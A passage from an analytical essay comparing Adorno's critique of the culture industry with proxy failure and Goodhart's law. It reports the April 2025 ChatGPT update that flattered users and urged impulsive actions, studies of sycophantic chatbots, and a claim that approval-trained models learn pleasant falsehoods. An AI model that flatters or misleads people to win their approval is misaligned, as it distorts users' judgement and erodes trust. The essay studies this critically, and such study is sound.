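The evidence on whether commercial culture is growing more uniform is mixed, and most of it concerns music. *Measuring the Evolution of Contemporary Western Popular Music* (Serrà et al., 2012) analysed 464,411 recordings from 1955 to 2010 and found that pitch sequences had become less varied, the palette of sounds more homogeneous, and recordings louder. *The Evolution of Popular Music* (Mauch et al., 2015) analysed about 17,000 songs from the American charts between 1960 and 2010 and found no progressive loss of diversity. Variety fell in the mid-1980s and then recovered.

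The two studies used different samples and different measures of variety, so their findings need not contradict each other. Neither can isolate the effect of engagement ranking, because the data in both end when streaming services had hardly begun to recommend music. The data also begin after the standards Adorno described were in place.

Adorno might have dismissed any variety that a computer found as pseudo-individualization. A fairer test would use his own criterion, whether a piece's parts are interchangeable. Researchers could replace the middle section of a little-known hit with one from another song, adjust the key and speed, and ask listeners whether anything seems out of place. They could do the same with lesser-known classical pieces. If listeners noticed the substitution equally often in both, that would be evidence against Adorno's distinction between popular and serious music.

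Personalization makes it harder to define uniformity on social media, because a million users may each see a narrow range of posts while the platform as a whole carries more kinds of material than any broadcaster ever did. Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's algorithm favoured anger and partisanship, but posts that share an emotional tone can still differ in content.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

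The question of approval also arises in private conversations with chatbots. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more flattering. Users posted examples of it praising bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained what had gone wrong with the update. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also noted that users' ratings can favour more agreeable answers. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

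Before the release, some expert testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's standard evaluations, none of which specifically tracked flattery, looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. OpenAI released it based on those results and later said this was the wrong decision.

The scores people gave in the moment differed from what they wanted from the system, as also happened when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users' approval in experiments. The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about how much the ratings contributed, because the company changed several things at once and did not publish their separate effects.

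The OpenAI case fits the culture industry thesis only in part. Many users saw through the flattery within days and objected, and the company responded. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that three days of praise had changed what people wanted from a chatbot. Because they still wanted the same things, the failure was easy to recognize.

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading AI models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, one of which had people discuss a real conflict from their own lives, flattering answers made participants surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

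These participants gave a considered opinion in favour of the flattering model, so asking for one would not have exposed the problem. The researchers recognized the harm only because they also measured the participants' willingness to make up with another person, which the participants were not rating. The experiments were too short to show whether people come to need such approval over time.

Evidence on longer use is less clear. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports on 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but participants decided how long to use it, so lonely people may simply have talked to it more.

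### What radio did not do

Adorno and Horkheimer described media that sent the same programmes to everyone. They contrasted the telephone, which lets each person speak, with radio, which makes everyone a listener to programmes that are "all exactly the same". Nobody had devised a way for listeners to reply. A social media feed, by contrast, responds to each user's pauses and clicks, and may show two people in the same room entirely different content.

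Horkheimer and Adorno foresaw a crude form of personalization. They described market researchers dividing consumers by income into red, green and blue areas, with each consumer supposed to choose the products made for his type. But that system treated everyone in an income group as the same, whereas a feed can exploit differences between people with the same income. A feed still ranks unlike posts on one scale of predicted engagement, which resembles what Adorno disliked about prices. His complaint that the industry ignores what is particular about its customers applies much less well.

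Adorno also doubted that companies followed their audiences. In a passage from *Minima Moralia*, his book of short reflections from the 1940s, he wrote that the industry "counterfeits" its customers' reactions more than it adapts to them. Verso published the passage online as *Theodor Adorno on the culture industry's mimetic regression*. The 1944 chapter describes executives who rejected anything that departed from their own ideas about consumers, and film-makers who distrusted any script not backed by a bestseller. A platform can show an unfamiliar video to a few hundred people at almost no cost and promote it if they keep watching. This largely removes the expense of trying anything new, which was one of Adorno's main reasons for expecting sameness.

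Above all, Adorno lacked a measure of effects. He distrusted the likes and dislikes that the Program Analyzer recorded, but he had no figures of his own to replace them. In 1963 he wrote that an imaginatively designed experiment could probably demonstrate the harm more clearly than the financial interests concerned would like. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment without X's cooperation and found a modest change in political opinions and in the accounts people followed, but no significant effect on people's satisfaction with their lives.

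## Whether Adorno's critique predicts proxy failure

Adorno's critique can look like a forecast of proxy failure because four claims about measurement are easy to run together:

- Omission: every measure leaves something out.
- Damage: pursuing a measure harms what it leaves out.
- Adaptation: measurement changes people until the harm no longer shows.
- Equivalence: treating unlike things as equivalent is wrong even when the measure is accurate.

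Hardly anyone disputes the omission claim. Neth treats omission as part of what a proxy is, and Adorno's term "nonidentical" refers to whatever a concept leaves out. Campbell and Strathern held versions of the damage claim, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved one under stated conditions. Horkheimer and Adorno made the adaptation claim about the audiences of the culture industry. The equivalence claim, which underlies Adorno's account of exchange, is the most distinctive of his claims, and Goodhart's law contains nothing like it. Adorno moved between these claims without saying so, which makes it hard to tell what would count as evidence for his critique.

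### From omission to damage

A description can omit something about an object without damaging the object, but the two are easy to confuse. Columbia Law School's *Adorno Reader for Hegel 1313 Updated* (2026) explains that every attempt to know an object leaves something out, "and thus its full essence will always be violated or distorted". If this means only that the description is incomplete, it repeats the omission claim. If it means that something happens to the object, it needs a further argument, because a botanist who catalogues a rose without mentioning its scent does nothing to the rose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary is similarly ambiguous when it describes thought as "suppressing or ignoring" the differences between objects, since ignoring something need not suppress it. A benefits office, for example, can ignore a man's baking for years without stopping him from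 baking.

A measure can leave things out without causing harm. For example, a university that admits the applicants with the highest entrance exam scores ignores their kindness, and each score depends partly on luck. The university will normally still get abler students than it would by lottery, and admitting them does not make them less kind. Adorno could object that the exam ranks very different people on one scale, but his 1952 defence of surveys suggests that he would have accepted the use of scores, provided the admissions officers remembered what the scores left out.

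A proxy can also fail without omitting anything. Neth mentions one that counts every feature but gives them the wrong weights. Suppose a school cares about reading three times as much as music but scores itself by adding the two. An hour of teaching adds either one point of reading or two points of music. If the school divides ten hours evenly, its score is 15 and the true value is 25. If it teaches only music, its score rises to 20 but the true value falls to 20.

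The school has treated a point of music as equivalent to a point of reading, which is close to the fault Adorno objected to. In this case an objection to false equivalence does point to a proxy failure. But the correct weights would prevent the failure while still putting reading and music on one scale.

### What a prediction has to specify

Optimizing a measure damages what it omits only if the two are linked in some way, such as by competing for the same resources. In Neth's example, an academic department maximizes its publication count. Its members have limited time, so they publish more by putting less thought into each paper, and end up flooding journals with variations on the same paper.

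*Culture in the Code* (Schmer-Galunder, 2026) retells a real case from James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*. In eighteenth-century Germany, foresters valued forests for their timber, so they planted trees at exact intervals and cleared the undergrowth. Timber production rose, and the method became the world standard for the next century. But the loss of leaf litter and plant variety degraded the soil and made the trees more vulnerable to disease and storms. People noticed the damage only after several generations. In Neth's model, the proxy keeps rising while the omitted features fall, but here the timber suffered too, because the trees depended on what the foresters had cleared away.

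One of Adorno's remarks fits this pattern closely. In *Negative Dialectics*, he wrote that the exchange principle increases society's productive forces but "simultaneously threatens these to an increasing degree with annihilation". A single cause produces both a gain and a growing danger, which is closer to proxy failure than anything else in his argument about concepts. But he mentions this in passing, as an example of a real contradiction, and does not explain how the exchange principle creates the danger. A reader could take him to mean economic crises, nuclear war or exhausted soil.

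A useful prediction would specify which measure will fail, what will suffer, roughly how much pressure will cause the failure, and what result would prove the prediction wrong. Gao and colleagues met most of these conditions when they fitted a curve to small samples of answers and then checked it on much larger ones. In his remark, Adorno names a principle that covers the whole of capitalism, but he doesn't say when the danger will become a loss.

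Knowing that a measure is incomplete does not tell a critic which omissions matter. A record of timber leaves out indefinitely many things, and the trees depended on only some of them. A critic who knew only that the record was incomplete could not have identified the undergrowth as one of these. The critic also could not have explained why waiting-time targets in English hospitals mostly helped patients while law schools kept gaming their rankings, since both measures leave out a great deal. Someone who expected every imperfect proxy to fail would have been wrong in most of the cases that Karwowski and colleagues computed.

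Adorno's critique could still help a forecaster decide where to look. A forester who asked what people mean by a forest, apart from its timber, would soon have thought of the undergrowth. But to make the forecast, the forester would have needed to know about soil and insects.

### A measure that never diverges

If a measure ranked every outcome exactly as the goal does, no matter how hard people optimized for it, Goodhart's law would give no reason to object to it. If Adorno would still have a reason, his critique includes a claim that Goodhart's law does not.

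Real examples are hard to find, because a measure can be perfect for one goal and poor for another. In September 2026, about 10,000 of OpenAI's software agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity, a point at which the velocity becomes infinite. The proof is 166 pages long, and a computer checked it in 616,000 lines of Lean, a language for formal proofs. Gamburd's *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), which opens with a quotation from Horkheimer and Adorno about thought imitating the machine, notes that nobody was yet known to have read the whole proof. Gamburd expects machines to produce proofs that no human can follow, because training rewards proofs that pass the checker, whether or not people can read them.

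The checker measures correctness about as well as anything could. If the goal is for mathematicians to understand more, Gamburd's complaint is that the checker omits what matters most and may damage it. Whether understanding will suffer depends on whether it competes with correctness for something scarce. In another case Gamburd describes, two mathematicians used machine assistance on a related problem, and one of them explained the main ideas to a colleague in a half-hour phone call.

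A thought experiment about taxes comes closer to the perfect case. In *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector*, Mökander and Schroeder (2024) draw on Weber, without relying on Adorno, to argue that some objections to AI in government arise because it works "too well". They imagine a state that reduces economic inequality by using AI to adjust its tax policy. The policy still excludes competing political values, overrides citizens' own sense of what they owe one another, and undermines the idea that people determine their own lives.

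The excluded values are another omission, which a fuller objective could correct. The other two drawbacks might remain even then, because they come from steering people towards a result, whatever it is. Mökander and Schroeder also see an advantage in such systems, because a government has to state its aims explicitly before a machine can pursue them, and citizens can then argue about those aims.

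Suppose a city allocates hours of home help by a score that ranks old people's needs exactly and that nobody can game. A widow who is losing her sight and a man who cannot manage the stairs both score 14, and both get the right amount of help. Goodhart's law would not apply. Adorno could still object on grounds of equivalence that the city has made two very different lives equal, and that its officials may come to see only the scores.

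A defender of the models has a good reply to this. Neth allows the true objective to be as complex as anyone likes, including fairness and justice. If it is bad for officials to see people as fourteens, the objective should include that harm, and a score that ignored it was never perfect. But a more accurate score would not help, since the harm comes from scoring people at all. The harm is more like a side effect of measurement, and the city should keep the score if the better allocation outweighs the indignity. Adorno might agree about keeping the score, because he feared what would replace comparison if people simply abolished it. But he would probably object to treating the indignity as an amount to subtract.

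Other objections that sound like Adorno's are really about damage to the thing being measured. Schmer-Galunder writes that a friendship pursued for its social utility is no longer a friendship. If so, a perfect measure of friendship would fall as soon as somebody began to cultivate friends for that reason, and they could see from it that they should stop, while a count of dinners together might keep rising. The example gives a reason to expect proxy failure when people pursue certain goods directly, but it does not show what would be wrong with a measure that never failed.

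Adorno's own method, determinate negation, is hard to apply in the perfect case. It requires a claim that falls short, and the city claims only that its score ranks needs correctly, which in this case is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Adorno as saying of the social mechanism that "one can tackle it only where it is inconsistent with itself". He would have to show either that the officials claim more than a correct ranking, for instance that they know the people they have scored, or that the scoring makes people suffer.

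He might also ask how the score came to fit so well. In *Negative Dialectics* he wrote that the spread of the exchange principle forces the whole world to become identical. If old people learned to mention only the needs that earned them hours, and eventually to notice only those, the score would fit them perfectly. Nobody could tell from the fit alone whether the score had always been right or people had adapted to it. But the city could look at records from before it introduced the score, or interview old people in places that never used one. If these showed much the same needs, that would be evidence against adaptation.

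### Whether the goal comes before the measure

A defender of Adorno can also challenge the assumption in the models that the goal used to judge whether a proxy has failed exists from the start. Adorno thought that people often discover what a concept demands only when they apply it. On his account, no official could first define freedom and then measure it badly. Schmer-Galunder likewise describes values as orientations that develop over time. She adds that an AI system trained on past data learns what people expressed under conditions that may no longer exist.

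One reply is that an ordering of outcomes may be enough, as it is for Neth's weaker conditions. Suppose teachers comparing three ways of running a school agree that lessons with a little drill are best, lessons alone are next best, and drill alone is worst. Test scores are lowest with lessons alone and highest with drill alone. A district that starts with lessons alone and keeps raising its scores will first reach the best school and then the worst. The teachers can see this without a unit for measuring education.

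The ordering does not have to be final either. If the teachers later decide that a little drill does more harm than good, they can still rank drill alone last, in which case the district has failed by both their old standard and their new one. Similarly, no plausible change in people's idea of good health care would justify the harm to the patients at Bristol Eye Hospital who lost part of their sight. The reply is weaker if the measure has changed the people who judge the results. A viewer whose tastes have shifted towards what a platform shows her may rank its output differently than she did before.

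A defender of Adorno could reply that the models already contain numbers, such as an amount of beauty, before anyone ranks the outcomes. Schmer-Galunder cites the physicist Norman Campbell, who held that people can truly measure only things that can be added together, and she says that beauty, justice and love cannot. This requirement seems too strict. She says that test scores meet it, but two pupils who each score 50 do not add up to one who scores 100, and a test may still be useful.

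The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum uses quantities, and it fails if "a little less beauty" has no meaning. But the basic reasoning requires only that a town can become uglier and that letting it do so frees something that can raise the score. People make such judgements without a unit of ugliness. Adorno could still object that the model separates beauty from happiness, since people may be happy in a town partly because it is beautiful. If the two were inseparable, an optimizer could not trade beauty for happiness. Pursuing happiness would then protect the town's beauty, so his objection would make this proxy failure less likely.

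### Criticizing a concept and revising a proxy

Neth's advice to stop and build a new proxy when things get worse resembles determinate negation, since in both cases one learns from a particular failure without needing a complete account of the goal in advance. Neth applies the idea to tests of machine intelligence. When an AI system passes a test such as playing chess, sceptics often say this is not what they meant by intelligence, and others accuse them of moving the goalposts. He thinks that moving them is often reasonable, because when a system passes without general intelligence, we learn what the test missed. In Adorno's terms, the sceptics have found that the test falls short of the concept of intelligence. This defence is weaker if the sceptics never say what would satisfy them.

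Neth's optimizer responds only after a decline, whereas a critic who follows Adorno can object while conditions are improving. For example, a wage worker's pay and choice of jobs may both be growing even though he still cannot leave employers as a class.

The critic may also be better at diagnosis. Neth admits that people who notice a decline may not know whether the proxy caused it, whereas a critic who uses determinate negation at least identifies something the proxy missed. But finding a gap does not show that it is serious enough to justify stopping. Every school test has gaps, so a district that dropped a test whenever someone found one could not keep using any test.

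Revising a proxy produces a new proxy, but Adorno did not think criticism had to produce a better concept. He thought that what people call synthesis in Hegel is mainly an insight into why the previous step was insufficient and what was lost by taking it. Suppose a school finds that its reading test doesn't measure whether children enjoy reading. It could add a question about enjoyment, or encourage enjoyment without scoring it. Neth's strategy allows the second choice, but Adorno gives a reason to consider it before anything has gone wrong.

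### Adorno in debates about machine learning

Developers use the term "ground truth" for the labels they treat as correct when they train and test a system. Martin (2023), who is not the Martin who criticized the F-scale, uses Adorno's negative dialectics to question this claim to truth in *Algorithmic Sovereignty*, a master's thesis in political science. He concludes that most machine learning, and all algorithmic security technology, rests on a claim to be identical with "bourgeois reality" and therefore reproduces the domination within it. He also thinks some systems could operate outside that reality and help change it.

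Suppose a border agency trains a system on records of which travellers its officers chose to search. The system could match the records perfectly and still repeat the officers' prejudices. Martin's argument is a good reason not to take high accuracy as proof that the labels are right, much as Adorno argued about the survey of musical taste. But it does not predict that accuracy will fall under pressure. Whether the labels are claimed to be identical to what they describe also depends on the people who use them, and a team that looks for errors in the labels does not make that claim.

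*AI Sprints* (Berry, 2025) proposes a method for doing research with language models in short, intensive sessions. Berry cites Horkheimer and Adorno's argument that quantification absorbs differences in quality, and warns that language models favour knowledge that people can quantify and formalize. In his hypothetical example, a model sorts interviews about insecure work under headings such as "wellbeing" and "work-life balance". These headings may reflect the management and self-help literature in the model's training data, and a researcher who accepts them could overlook questions about power. Berry also argues that abstraction reshapes the world to fit the model, which is a version of the adaptation claim.

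His evidence comes from writing a program of about 1,000 lines with Google's Gemini, which kept recommending code that did not work. This is a good illustration of misplaced confidence, but it does not show that language models suppress qualitative differences. Researchers could test that by asking sociologists and a model to sort the same interviews independently. They would also have to examine the sociologists' categories, since a category like "power" can also hide differences between workers.

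Schmer-Galunder criticizes what she calls "thin alignment", optimizing AI for signals of human behaviour without their context. Her paper is a conceptual review that draws on anthropology, contains no new data and does not cite Adorno. Her boldest argument is that defining values precisely does not make them suitable targets for optimization. She accepts that optimization works well for finding shorter routes or reducing error rates, where it is clear what counts as better, but she thinks even a well-specified version of a human value crowds out the original.

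The forest example does not support this stronger claim, because timber yield was a crude measure of a forest's value, and its failure does not show that a precise measure would also have failed. Schmer-Galunder argues separately that some values have a right amount, so maximizing them overshoots. Courage, for instance, involves taking some risks, but not as many as possible. This is a good objection to scoring people by the risks they take, but a precise definition of courage would already include that limit.

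Horkheimer and Adorno's account of means-end reasoning can support a similar argument about chatbots. If developers train a chatbot only to win approval, it may learn to tell users pleasant falsehoods. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 fits this prediction. But the prediction depends on what users reward, and a developer could have made it from the ratings without any theory of reason. Adorno's account is more relevant to why a company would make approval a target.
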